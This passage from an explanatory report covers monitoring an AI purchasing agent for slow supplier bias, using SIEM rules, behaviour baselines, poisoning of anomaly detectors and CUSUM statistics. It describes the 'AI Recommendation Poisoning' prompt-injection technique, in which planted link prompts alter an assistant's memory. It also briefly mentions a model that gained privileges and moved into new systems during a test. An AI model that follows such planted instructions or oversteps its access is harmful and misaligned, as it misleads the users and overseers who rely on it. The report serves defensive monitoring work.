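The rule needs the supplier field, which common default logs leave out. Even a log that includes the field may not reach the SIEM. Most vendors charge by log volume, and ASD's ACSC advises organisations to send only security feeds to the SIEM and to extract only the fields that security analysis needs. An engineer following this advice would have little reason to keep the name of a printer paper supplier.

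The rule could also stop working without anybody noticing. ASD's ACSC warns that a failed query often returns no report, which staff can mistake for having nothing to report. Microsoft's *Create a custom analytics rule from scratch* recommends that certain queries substitute a blank for a missing field so that they don't fail. If a software update renamed the supplier field, a query with this safeguard would find no recommendations for A and never raise an alert. A companion rule could check that the recommendations for A and B add up to the total.

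The rule must also cover a long enough window. Sentinel's scheduled rules can look back at most 14 days. Clive_Watson (2022), a contributor to Microsoft's user forum, attributed this limit to performance. For Google's product, Google Cloud's *Match section syntax* gives a maximum of 72 hours, but a post on the Google Cloud security community site announces an extension from 48 hours to 14 days. The difference matters for the purchasing agent because three working days contain only 150 orders. Chance alone would push an unbiased agent above 55% in about 11% of three-day periods, compared with about 1% of fortnights.

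An organisation can get around these limits with Sentinel's data lake, a separate long-term store where scheduled searches can cover up to 12 years if the organisation has kept the data. Microsoft suggests using such searches to study patterns over several months and feeding the results into detection rules or dashboards. A monthly search could save A's share, and an ordinary rule could then examine the saved figures. However, Sentinel's standard retention is 90 days and longer storage costs extra, according to a Microsoft table reproduced by the security blogger Appel.

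Someone also has to choose the threshold. At a threshold of 55%, a single run would flag an unbiased agent about 1% of the time. It would flag the purchasing agent about 90% of the time in month eight, when that agent gives A 58% of its orders. A lower threshold would catch the bias earlier but raise more false alarms.

Sentinel can simulate a new rule's last 50 runs on existing data. But for a rule that runs every two weeks, 50 runs would span nearly two years, and 90 days of data cover only six complete runs. An administrator who saw no alerts in those six runs would learn very little about an error that occurs in 1% of runs.

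Finally, the rule needs an owner in purchasing who knows what a fair share is and can set the limit, change it when the contracts change, and help judge the alerts. ASD's ACSC recommends giving a SIEM an accountable System Owner from the team that maintains it. That person can approve the rule but probably doesn't know whether a contract promises supplier A 62% of the orders.

Many agents may have no such owner. The opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine describes agents that move from trial to daily use with nobody fully responsible for reviewing changes in their behaviour. If alerts about A's share went only to a security analyst, the analyst would probably look for a stolen password or an unfamiliar network address, find neither, and close the case.

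The purchasing department could run the same count on its order book without a SIEM, and for a single agent this would be simpler. But a SIEM may also hold records of model updates, logins and clicked links, which could help explain why A's share rose.

### AI Recommendation Poisoning

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in people's AI assistants. Its security researchers named the technique AI Recommendation Poisoning. It relies on two ordinary features of assistants: a web link can open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, and many assistants save facts from one conversation for later ones.

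A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its web page. When a visitor clicks it, an assistant opens and summarises the page. The prompt in the button's link also contains an instruction to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source on finance. An assistant that saves this instruction may treat it as the user's own preference in later conversations.

In Microsoft's invented example, a chief financial officer clicks such a button on a blog post and forgets about it. Weeks later, the officer asks the assistant to research cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company it had been told to favour, and the officer's firm commits millions to a contract.

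The researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence assistants' memories for promotional purposes, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Many were instructions to remember a website as a source to cite, and the most aggressive inserted whole passages of advertising copy. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft attributes the technique's rapid spread to freely available tools, some of which are marketed as a way for websites to "build presence in AI memory".

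These numbers don't show how common the technique is. The sample came from email, but Microsoft mainly describes buttons on websites and says the links also arrived by email in only some cases.

Microsoft published three searches that customers can run on their own logs. They cover links in emails, links in messages on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, and links that users clicked, if the customer's software records clicks. Each search finds links to well-known assistants, decodes the prompt inside the link and checks it for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite".

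Keyword searches like these can flag harmless prompts and miss harmful ones. A harmless link that asks an assistant to summarise an article and suggest future research would match, because "future" is on the list. Microsoft warns users to watch for the phrases "always" and "from now on", but its sample searches don't include either, so they could miss a prompt that relied on those phrases.

The searches also miss instructions that reach an assistant by other routes, such as hidden text in a document or a prompt that a user copies and pastes. A click on a website button may not appear in email or chat, though Microsoft notes that analysts can apply similar searches to web proxy logs and browser history.

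### Finding a cause and finding an effect

A match shows that somebody received or clicked a link meant to bias the assistant. For B to lose an order as a result, the assistant must also save the link's instruction, the instruction must change a later recommendation, and a buyer must follow that recommendation.

Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied by assistant and changed as protections evolved. In several cases, behaviour previously reported in Copilot could no longer be reproduced. Microsoft counted attempts to bias assistants but gave no figure for how many recommendations changed as a result.

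The search for planted links and the count of recommendations therefore detect different things:

| What happened | Search for planted links | Count of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Someone clicks a planted link for A, but the agent ignores the instruction | Match | A's share stays at 50% |
| Someone clicks a planted link for A, and the agent follows the instruction | Match | A's share rises |
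| A new model version prefers A's product descriptions | No match | A's share rises |

An investigator can't tell from a match alone whether any supplier lost business, or from a rising share alone what caused the rise. An investigator with both can compare their dates. If somebody clicked a planted link for A just before A's share began to rise, the investigator can delete the saved instruction and see whether the share falls back.

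A match is worth acting on even if nobody can measure an effect, because deleting a saved instruction is quick and measuring a bias may take months of orders. An assistant that helps choose one large contract a year will never make enough recommendations for anyone to measure a bias, so searching for planted links may be one of the few practical checks on it.

The sample searches cover a week of logs, and analysts can extend them to 30 days, but the effect of a planted link may take longer to appear. Suppose someone clicked a planted link at the start of month one, and the purchasing agent's preference for A then grew as it saved more of its own recommendations. The 55% rule would raise its first alert in month six, about five months after the click. An investigator who then searched the last 30 days of logs would find no match and might wrongly rule out a planted link.

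Regular searches would avoid this problem if they left no gaps. The one-week search would need to run every week, because running it once a month would cover less than a quarter of the year.

A saved instruction can also outlast the logs that show how it arrived, so an investigator should check the agent's memory, where the instruction may still be readable. Microsoft gives users similar advice, and Microsoft 365 Copilot has a settings page where they can view and delete saved memories.

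### Why most alerts may be false

Even an accurate rule can produce mostly false alerts if very few agents are drifting. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 agents like the purchasing agent, five of which are drifting, and a rule flags 90% of the drifting agents and 1% of the rest, about as the 55% rule would if the drifting agents had reached month eight. The rule would flag four or five drifting agents and about ten that are not drifting.

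| | Agents | Expected alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 5 | 4.5 |
| Not drifting | 995 | About 10 |

About 31% of the alerts are real. If D means that an agent is drifting and F means that the rule flags it, Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

P(D | F) = P(D) P(F | D) / [P(D) P(F | D) + P(not D) P(F | not D)]

= (0.005 × 0.9) / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.31

Even if the rule wrongly flags only 1% of unbiased agents, many of its alerts can be false when drifting agents are rare. Ignoring that rarity and expecting nearly every alert to be real is known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the idea to software that looks for break-ins.

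He imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both intrusions and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one harmless event in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

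Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms, and less on how well it recognises intrusions. The same is true of the 1,000 agents:

| Drifting agents flagged | Other agents flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 31% |
| 100% | 1% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 47% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 82% |

If each alert took one person a day to investigate, every fortnightly run would create more than 14 days of work, too much for one full-time employee. About ten of those days would be spent on agents with nothing wrong with them.

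People may also stop paying attention to alerts. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this with security staff, but studies of operators at sites such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm when half of its warnings are false. ASD's ACSC warns that "alert fatigue" can cause security teams to miss real incidents or respond late.

Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed his figures for how often intrusions occur. An organisation probably won't know how many of its agents are drifting either. If just one agent in 1,000 were drifting, about 8% of the rule's alerts would be real.

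He also assumed that each intrusion affected only ten log records, and noted that someone using a stolen account might affect many more. Drifting agents similarly leave a lot of evidence, because their bias usually persists into the next fortnight. Suppose analysts investigate only agents that the rule flags twice in a row. If the results of the two runs are independent, the rule will flag about four of the five drifting agents twice, but on average only 0.1 of the other 995. About 98% of these repeated alerts would be real. Waiting for the second flag adds another fortnight's delay, during which B would lose 40 orders to an agent in month eight.

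Waiting for a second alert filters out only false alarms caused by chance. An agent that buys for a region where B often can't deliver in time may have good reason to recommend A for 65% of orders. The rule will probably flag that agent every two weeks until somebody who knows about the delivery problem raises the agent's limit.

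## Behaviour baselines that move with the agent

Somebody has to choose the limit for a SIEM rule about supplier A's share, such as 55%. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) software learns its limits from the past behaviour of each user, account or agent. This saves work, but the software can miss slow drift, because the drifting behaviour becomes part of the record it learns from.

### How the software builds a profile

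UEBA software uses logs to calculate numbers called features, such as how many emails an account sends in a day. It works out what is typical over a period, then scores new activity by how far it departs from that. If the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alert.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a very simple version of this method. The software treats each past observation as a point x, with one coordinate per feature, and averages n of these points to find their centre:

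c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

It then flags a new point x if its distance from the centre, ‖x − c‖, is greater than a fixed radius r.

Suppose the only feature is the number of emails the purchasing agent sends per working day, the average is 50 and the radius is 20. A day with 75 emails scores 25 and raises an alert. A day with 50 emails scores zero, even if all 50 recommend A.

Commercial products track many more features. Exabeam, which sells UEBA software, says in its July 2026 white paper *Agent Behavior Analytics* that a baseline usually takes about 14 days of activity to form. Some rules need 7 or 28 days, and others need no baseline. Since a single alert is usually weak evidence, the software groups alerts into a case when several occur close together and their combined risk is high enough.

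The monitoring software learns what is normal from the agent's own behaviour, so it will miss a bias that was there from the first day.

### Why agents are harder to profile than people

Agents may work all night, call dozens of services within seconds and gain new permissions as their jobs expand, while most people work regular hours and use the same few programs. An Exabeam executive therefore argues in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that organisations should compare each agent with its own usual behaviour rather than a human's.

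It is difficult to build a baseline for an agent that uses several accounts. In an example from Exabeam's white paper, the logs record one agent's calls to a code repository under "API_KEY_12345", its database logins under "svc-agent-bot" and its emails under a third name. The software treats these as three separate entities, and Exabeam is still researching how to link them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends giving agents distinct identities. Darktrace's *AI Agents Securing the Path from Intent to Action* points out that this also makes it possible to monitor each agent separately.

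Many agents also exist for only hours or days, which Exabeam acknowledges is too short for the software to build a baseline. If an organisation started a new purchasing agent with a new account for every order, it would create 12,000 accounts in a year, and none would last long enough to have a profile.

Products differ in whether they profile agents. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a shorter brief from February 2026 with the same title as the white paper, describes five models that look for risky actions "instead of profiling individual agents". An Exabeam announcement, reposted in Jozi Gist's *Exabeam Confronts AI Insider Threats*, describes "dynamic" profiles of users and their agents. An organisation that wants to detect drift would need something like these profiles.

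### What the vendors' features measure

Simon Hunt, chief product officer of Securonix, argues that behaviour analytics can catch agents misusing valid permissions. He describes an agent that normally reads a few internal documents and summarises them for one team. If the agent suddenly retrieves much more data, opens unfamiliar folders or uses tools it rarely touches, someone should investigate, even if its permissions allow every step.

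This is a reasonable argument, but Securonix and Exabeam both sell the software they recommend, and they make their case mainly with hypothetical examples.

Most of those examples involve a sudden change in access, volume or tool use. The announcement in Jozi Gist lists request volumes, token usage, tool calls, web sessions and outbound activity. Exabeam's sample alerts include a user's first successful use of an AI agent's tool and an abnormal number of AI requests. The OpenAI model that Hunt mentions, which reached Hugging Face's infrastructure during a test, gained new privileges and moved into new systems, and these features are designed to detect such changes. They would probably also detect the change in the Hong Kong experiment's email agent, whose searches began to return many more contacts.

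The purchasing agent's searches, tool calls and email volume stay the same all year. The TechRadar article recommends a more relevant check, which is whether an agent's sequence of actions still fits its objective. However, recommending any approved supplier fits the purchasing agent's objective. The software can detect the bias only if somebody adds a feature for supplier A's share of the recommendations.

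### Comparing the agent with last month

If the organisation adds A's monthly share to the agent's profile, the software can compare it with a rolling baseline, which it updates continuously from the agent's own activity, or a fixed baseline, which stays the same until somebody replaces it.

Even an unbiased agent's share varies from month to month by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

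√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.58 percentage points

An alarm line three standard errors from the baseline keeps false alarms rare. With a baseline fixed at 50%, the line is at 54.7%.

The simplest rolling baseline is the previous month's share. That share also varies by chance, so the standard error of the difference between the two months is larger, at √2 × 1.58 ≈ 2.24 points. A's share must rise by more than 6.7 points in a single month to raise an alarm.

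The table gives the probability of an alarm under each method, assuming that random variation affects each order independently and that the agent split its orders evenly before month one.

| | Compared with the previous month | Compared with a fixed 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm line | 6.7 points above the previous month | 54.7% |
| Chance of an alarm in month one | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Chance of an alarm in month five | 0.5% | 56% |
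| Chance of an alarm in month twelve | 0.4% | Nearly 100% |
| Chance of at least one alarm in the year | About 6% | Nearly 100% |
| The same for an unbiased agent | About 1.5% | About 1.6% |

Both methods raise about the same number of false alarms, but only the fixed baseline is likely to catch the drift. A's expected share crosses the fixed line in month five, when it reaches 55%. The alarm has a 75% chance of going off by the end of that month, by which time B has lost 150 orders, and a 95% chance by the end of month six.

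The rolling baseline fails because it rises with the agent's share. Each month's expected share is one percentage point above the last, less than half a standard error, and the higher share then becomes the next month's baseline. An agent that drifted twice as fast would reach 74% in month twelve and have only about a 15% chance of setting off an alarm during the year.

A longer window makes the baseline slower to follow the agent. If the software averages the previous k months and A's share rises by d points a month, the baseline eventually trails the current share by

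d × (k + 1) / 2 points

With a three-month window, the purchasing agent's baseline trails the expected share by two points, less than the 5.5 points needed to reach the alarm line. With a twelve-month window, it would eventually trail by 6.5 points, more than the 4.9 needed. If the twelve-month window started out full of even months, the expected share would cross the alarm line in month seven, two months later than with the fixed baseline.

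But slower drift can get past the longer window. If an agent's preference grew by a quarter of a point a month, it would exceed a twelve-month baseline by only 1.6 points. The preference would take four years to reach 62%, and once the window held only drifting months, the chance of an alarm in any month would be about 2%.

A fixed baseline taken from the agent's record can include chance variation or earlier drift. Suppose the organisation didn't know that 50% was the right share and used the 1,000 orders from the month before the drift as its baseline. With chance variation in the baseline, the alarm line would be about 56.7%, and A's expected share would cross it in month seven. If the organisation recorded its baseline in month six instead, the baseline would be about 56% and the alarm line about 62.7%, so the agent would probably finish the year without an alarm.

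These calculations test each month separately. A cumulative test, which adds up small excesses over several months, can detect the same drift with less evidence.

### Attackers who moved the baseline on purpose

Researchers studying attackers who could exploit this weakness have known about it since at least 2008. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested a detector on traffic data from Abilene, a large network with 12 connection points, measured every five minutes.

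The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a dataset. If traffic on several links regularly rises and falls together, PCA treats this as one pattern. The detector learned four such patterns and flagged traffic they couldn't explain.

The simulated attacker aimed to overwhelm a target by flooding one route with traffic, which is known as a denial-of-service attack. During the week before, the attacker added extra traffic, called chaff, to the same route. The chaff made traffic vary more in the data used to train the detector, so the later flood looked less unusual. The detector missed 4% of attacks without chaff, and 24% when the attacker increased traffic on the route's links by an average of 10%.

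A slower attack, called the Boiling Frog strategy, worked even better. The attacker increased the volume by 5% each week for three weeks, and then had a 50% chance of evading detection. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* found that this strategy needed much less chaff than a fast attack and took only moderately longer.

Deleting suspicious data before each update doesn't keep gradual drift out of the baseline. In *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, minus any anomalies it had found. Chaff that was too gradual to raise an alarm stayed in the data. The purchasing agent's gradually drifting orders would also stay in the baseline if the software left out only the months it had flagged.

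*ANTIDOTE* also proposed a defence that replaces the variance, which extreme values strongly affect, with a measure based on the median, and adjusts the alarm threshold to match. The new detector resisted poisoning much better and performed about as well as the original on clean data. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in a later book chapter, *Integrity Attack Case Study*.

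However, the median is unlikely to help with the purchasing agent, because it works by limiting the influence of unusual values and a steady rise has none. From month seven to month eleven, A's share rises from 57% to 61%, and both the mean and the median are 59%.

### How much of the record the attacker controls

Kloft and Laskov worked out how much data an attacker needs to move the centre of a profile. The attacker's best strategy is to add points at the edge of what the detector accepts. Each point pulls the centre slightly towards the attacker's goal, which moves the edge and lets the next point go further.

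If the detector keeps only its latest n points, i attack points can move the centre by i/n radii. If it keeps every point it has accepted, each new point shifts the centre less than the last, and the centre moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. The table shows the difference for a detector that starts with 1,000 points.

| Distance the centre moves | Attack points needed if the detector keeps the latest 1,000 points | Attack points needed if it keeps every point |
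|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | At least 1,700 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | At least 19,000 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | At least 147,000 |

Keeping every point is much safer, but it makes the detector slow to adjust when normal behaviour changes, and adjusting to those changes is the reason for updating it.

Attackers usually control only part of the traffic, and ordinary traffic pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov showed that an attacker who supplies a fraction ν of the data can move the centre by at most ν/(1 − ν) radii on average, if the detector accepts all the ordinary traffic. An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can therefore move it by at most 0.11 radii on average, no matter how long the attack continues. Using real web requests and 20 types of attack, they calculated that the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type. For one attack with a calculated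 minimum of 15.2%, a simulated attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

They also proposed monitoring the detector's false alarms. As the centre moves away from ordinary traffic, some of that traffic falls outside the radius and sets off alarms. If the false-alarm rate passes a limit, the operator can stop the updates and restore an earlier, safe version of the profile.

Neither protection would work well for the purchasing agent, because its profile contains only its own recommendations. In effect, ν is 1, so no ordinary traffic pulls the centre back and the limit of ν/(1 − ν) disappears. No unaffected orders would set off false alarms either.

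The comparison is limited because the agent isn't trying to fool the detector. Kloft and Laskov's attacker moves the centre as fast as the detector allows, while the purchasing agent moves by only one point a month. But an agent's own record can shift the baseline even if the agent doesn't intend it to.

Comparing the agent with a group would restore some of the protection. If ten purchasing agents did similar work and only one was drifting, it would supply a tenth of the group's data, so it could move the group's average only a little. The comparison would fail if all ten used the same language model and an update gave them the same preference for A.

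Later researchers extended this work to other detectors. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* noted that earlier studies had covered only simple anomaly detection methods, and it applied poisoning to a more complex type of classifier. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) examined neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and keep learning while they run. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* also examined how well such attacks work against a system that actively resists them. More recently, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied attacks on drift detectors themselves in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. These studies all concern deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how often an agent would shift its own baseline by accident.

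### The cost of a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline keeps raising alarms after any legitimate change that shifts the agent's behaviour far enough. Suppose an unbiased purchasing agent splits its orders evenly among suppliers until the organisation signs a contract promising supplier A 60% of them, which the agent then follows. A fixed baseline would raise an alarm almost every month until somebody replaced it. A rolling baseline would have about a 93% chance of raising an alarm in the first month, and then the software would treat 60% as normal.

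One alarm is useful here, because somebody should confirm that the change was intentional. A dozen would only add to alert fatigue.

The burden is smaller if the organisation uses fixed baselines only where slow drift could do harm. The number of emails an agent sends may double because the organisation has opened a new office, so a rolling baseline makes sense there. A's share shouldn't change just because there are more orders, so it can have a fixed baseline that somebody replaces when the contracts change. A rolling comparison on the same share can also pick up sudden jumps.

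### Who should approve a reset

Resetting a fixed baseline too readily turns it into a rolling one. Suppose A's share sets off the alarm in month five, at 55%, and the agent's owner accepts 55% as normal and resets the baseline to it. The alarm line moves to 59.7%, and A's share crosses it in month ten. If the owner then resets the baseline to 60%, the line moves to 64.6%, and the year ends without another alarm. By then B has lost 780 orders, even though the software worked correctly both times.

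A reset should therefore depend on a reason that doesn't come from the agent's own record, such as a signed contract or evidence that B's deliveries have become less reliable. The agent's more frequent recommendations of A aren't such a reason, since they are what set off the alarm. Hunt warns that a departure from the baseline may be misuse or a legitimate change, and that analysts need enough context to tell which.

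Many organisations may not have settled who decides what is normal. Abnormal AI, a security company, surveyed 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to IT Brew, 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents, while 87% of security teams claimed that their behavioural baselining was "mostly or comprehensively operationalized". The 87% refers to baselines for users or systems in general, so it could include companies with good baselines for their staff and none for their agents.

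The survey also found that 43% of respondents planned to spend most of their behavioural monitoring budget on agents over the next two years. Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in these results. 01net's *Abnormal AI Brings OpenAI Daybreak Models Into AI Cloud Security* reports that the company offers a product that detects risky behaviour by agents.

Patricia Titus, an executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies often lack a proper inventory of their agents. She recommends giving each agent an owner, who should define what is normal for it. The purchasing agent's owner would probably be somebody in purchasing, as for the SIEM rule.

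But the owner may want the agent to look successful, or may have come to prefer A after reading hundreds of recommendations for it. It would be safer if the owner proposed a reset and someone who doesn't rely on the agent, such as an internal auditor, approved it. The approval should record the old and new baselines, the date and the reason. If the auditor also compares the latest share with the original 50% once a year, a series of small resets can't hide the total change.

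A software update can also reset the baseline without anyone approving it. If the organisation installs a new version of the agent in month six and the UEBA software treats it as a new account, the UEBA software will spend about two weeks learning a new baseline and then treat a share of about 56% as normal. The organisation can avoid this by carrying the old baseline over to the new version.

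## How many outputs it takes to detect a small bias

An organisation that logs every recommendation and knows the fair share still has to distinguish bias from chance. The number of orders this takes rises steeply as the bias gets smaller. If supplier A's share jumps from 50% to 60% and stays there, a standard test needs about 570 orders to raise an alarm. If the share rises only to 52%, the same test needs about 14,400 orders, which is more than a year of the purchasing agent's work.

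### Luck and sampling error

With an even split of n orders, the standard error of A's count is √n / 2, or about 16 orders in 1,000 and 50 in 10,000.

A constant bias adds up faster than luck does. If A's share exceeds 50% by d (0.02 for a share of 52%), A's expected excess after n orders is dn. Dividing by the standard error gives

excess in standard errors = dn / (√n / 2) = 2d√n

An unbiased agent crosses an alarm line of three standard errors by chance only about once in 740 tests. A biased agent's expected excess reaches that line after n = 2.25 / d² orders, where d is its share minus 50%, written as a decimal. That is 225 orders for a share of 60%, 5,625 for 52% and 22,500 for 51%. Halving the bias quadruples the number of orders needed.

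At exactly that number of orders, the biased agent has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold, because random variation lowers the observed share as often as it raises it. The organisation needs about 11,500 orders to have a 90% chance of detecting a share of 52%.

### Adding up the months

The University of the Aegean's *CUSUM charts for detecting persistent shifts* states that, in quality control, judging each period alone works well for large, sudden shifts but ignores useful recent history when the shift is small and persistent.

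The table illustrates the difference using the purchasing agent. It gives A's expected excess over an even split for each month alone and then for the running total.

| Month | That month's excess | In standard errors | Total excess | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.3 | 30 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.9 | 60 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.5 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 50 | 3.2 | 150 | 4.2 |
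| 6 | 60 | 3.8 | 210 | 5.4 |

The running total passes three standard errors at the end of month four, a month before any single month does. A real agent's total would have a slightly better than even chance of passing that threshold by then and about a 90% chance by the end of month five, compared with 75% for the month-by-month test against a fixed 50%.

A running total works this well only if it starts when the drift does. Suppose the agent had split its orders evenly for two years before it began to favour A. Those 24,000 orders would increase the standard error without adding to the excess, so the total wouldn't reach 3.2 standard errors until month seven. By then B would have lost 280 orders instead of 100.

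### Looking too often

Analysts who watch a running total will want to check it often, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tests each month's orders separately and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, an unbiased agent has a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Twelve checks of a running total carry a smaller risk because successive totals overlap, but it is still about 20%, four times what the analyst intended.

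With the stricter three-standard-error line, twelve monthly checks raise the risk of a false alarm to at most 1.6%. But if an analyst checks after every order and never stops, an unbiased agent is certain to cross the line eventually, even if the line is set at four standard errors, or ten. An organisation that wants to monitor continuously therefore needs a different kind of rule.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page proposed one in 1954, the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM. It keeps a score that rises when the evidence favours a bias and never falls below zero. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, give the general version. For the purchasing agent it works as follows:

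1. Choose the reference share, p₀ = 50%, and a biased share worth catching, such as p₁ = 52%.
2. Start the score W at zero.
3. If the next order goes to A, add ln(p₁ / p₀), which is 0.039. If it goes to B, add ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)), which is −0.041.
4. If the score is now negative, set it back to zero.
5. Raise an alarm if the score has reached a threshold, a. Otherwise return to step 3.

Writing Zₙ for the amount added after order n, the whole method is

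Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ)

While the agent splits its orders evenly, the score falls by an average of 0.0008 per order and keeps returning to zero. Once A's share reaches 52%, the score rises by the same average amount and climbs towards the threshold. Because of step 4, two years of even splitting don't dilute the evidence of a bias that starts in the third year.

A CUSUM designed for p₁ = 60% rises on average only when A's share is above 55%, so it would mostly miss an agent that settled at 54%. One designed for p₁ = 55% rises on average when the share is above 52.5%. With the threshold of 11.5 explained below, it would typically catch the purchasing agent around the end of month five.

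### How long CUSUM takes

Lorden showed in 1971 how the delay depends on the false alarms an organisation will accept. Let γ be the average number of outputs between false alarms. Setting the threshold to ln γ guarantees at least that many, and the average delay in detecting a real change is then approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / I

where I is the average amount of information each output carries about the change. Lorden also proved that, as γ grows, no method with the same limit on false alarms can do better than this in the worst case. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, Moustakides strengthened the result in 1986 by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal, for any γ, if the threshold gives exactly that rate of false alarms.

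For yes-or-no outcomes, *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) gives the information as

I = p₁ ln(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

This is the average amount the score gains per order once the bias has begun. For a small gap d above 50% it is close to 2d², which is where the inverse square comes from. With one false alarm per 100,000 orders, ln γ is 11.5, and the formula gives these delays:

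| A's constant share | Information per order | Orders until the alarm | Orders B loses by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | 57,600 | 576 |
| 52% | 0.0008 | 14,400 | 288 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 2,300 | 115 |
| 60% | 0.0201 | 570 | 57 |

As the last column shows, B loses more orders in total before the alarm when the bias is smaller. It loses fewer each month, but the bias goes undetected for much longer. At 51%, B loses ten times as many orders before the alarm as at 60%.

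The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms much rarer adds little to it. Allowing one false alarm per million orders instead of one per 100,000 lengthens the delay by 20%.

These delays are rough estimates, and they are too long for small biases. The threshold of 11.5 guarantees an average of at least 100,000 orders between false alarms, but for a CUSUM designed to detect 52%, the actual average is over 100 million by a standard approximation. An analyst who accepts one false alarm per 100,000 orders could lower the threshold to about 4.4 and detect the bias after about 4,300 orders. The same adjustment for 60% cuts the delay to about 330 orders. The smaller bias still takes 13 times as long to detect, down from 25.

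### A bias in one category

All of this assumes that the agent favours A in every kind of order. Suppose instead that it drifts only when it buys printer paper, which accounts for 50 of its 1,000 monthly orders, and splits all other orders evenly. A's share of the paper orders rises from 51% to 62% over the year, just as its overall share did in the earlier example.

In month twelve, A receives 31 of the 50 paper orders and 475 of the other 950, or 50.6% overall. Over the whole year, B has lost 39 orders out of 12,000, which is 0.7 standard errors and too few to distinguish from chance. If A's share of paper orders then stayed at 62%, B's loss across all orders would take about six years, including the first, to reach three standard errors.

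Counting the paper orders separately works much better. After twelve months, A's excess of 39 orders is 3.2 standard errors, which the agent-wide drift reached after four months. The proportions are identical in both cases, but the analyst has a twentieth of the data.

### The price of testing 20 categories

The analyst wouldn't know in advance that paper was the problem, so they would have to test all 20 categories of 50 orders each. If every test carried a 5% risk of a false alarm, an unbiased agent would have a 64% chance of setting off at least one.

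The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk of a single check at the level of one three-standard-error test, the analyst has to raise the threshold for each category to about 3.8 standard errors. If A's share of the paper orders stays at 62% after month twelve, the total crosses the higher threshold in month fourteen instead of month twelve, a small delay compared with six years. Detecting a constant bias at the higher threshold takes about 60% more orders.

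The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. For each category, the analyst calculates the probability that chance alone would produce an excess at least as large, then ranks the categories from least to most probable. The limit is 0.05 / 20 for the smallest probability, 2 × 0.05 / 20 for the second smallest, and so on. The analyst finds the last category that meets its limit and flags it along with every category ranked above it. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged categories to 5% or less. The procedure helps when several categories are biased, because the limit loosens down the ranking. With only one biased category, the limit is about as strict as under the simple correction.

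*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates an audit with 1,000 observations spread over 26 groups, or about 38 per group. Because the groups are so small, the audit checks each one against a tolerance instead of looking for every small departure from the reference.

Some groups are too small to test. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing models that predict patients' risks, flags groups below a minimum size and, for the other groups, reports the smallest disparity it could have detected. It doesn't treat a weak test as evidence that no disparity exists. An auditor could apply the same rule to the paper orders. In one month's 50 orders, three standard errors is 21 percentage points, so "no bias found" would mean only that A's share was probably not far above 70%.

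### Tests that allow constant checking

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but it will raise one eventually. An auditor who plans to accuse somebody of discrimination may want the stronger guarantee that the probability of ever making a false accusation stays below 5%, however often they check the data. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) brought a family of tests with this property to fairness auditing in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*.

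The idea is to imagine a sceptic who starts with £1 and bets on each of the agent's choices before seeing it. Suppose she stakes 4% of her money, at even odds, on every order going to A. Her money grows by 4% when A wins and shrinks by 4% when B does. If the agent is unbiased, this is a fair game, and no betting strategy can be expected to make a profit. A theorem called Ville's inequality turns this into a guarantee:

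P(her money ever reaches £1/α) ≤ α

So if the auditor ever has £20, either the agent is biased or something has happened that had at most a 5% chance. That 5% limit covers all the times she might check, so she can look after each order and stop at any time.

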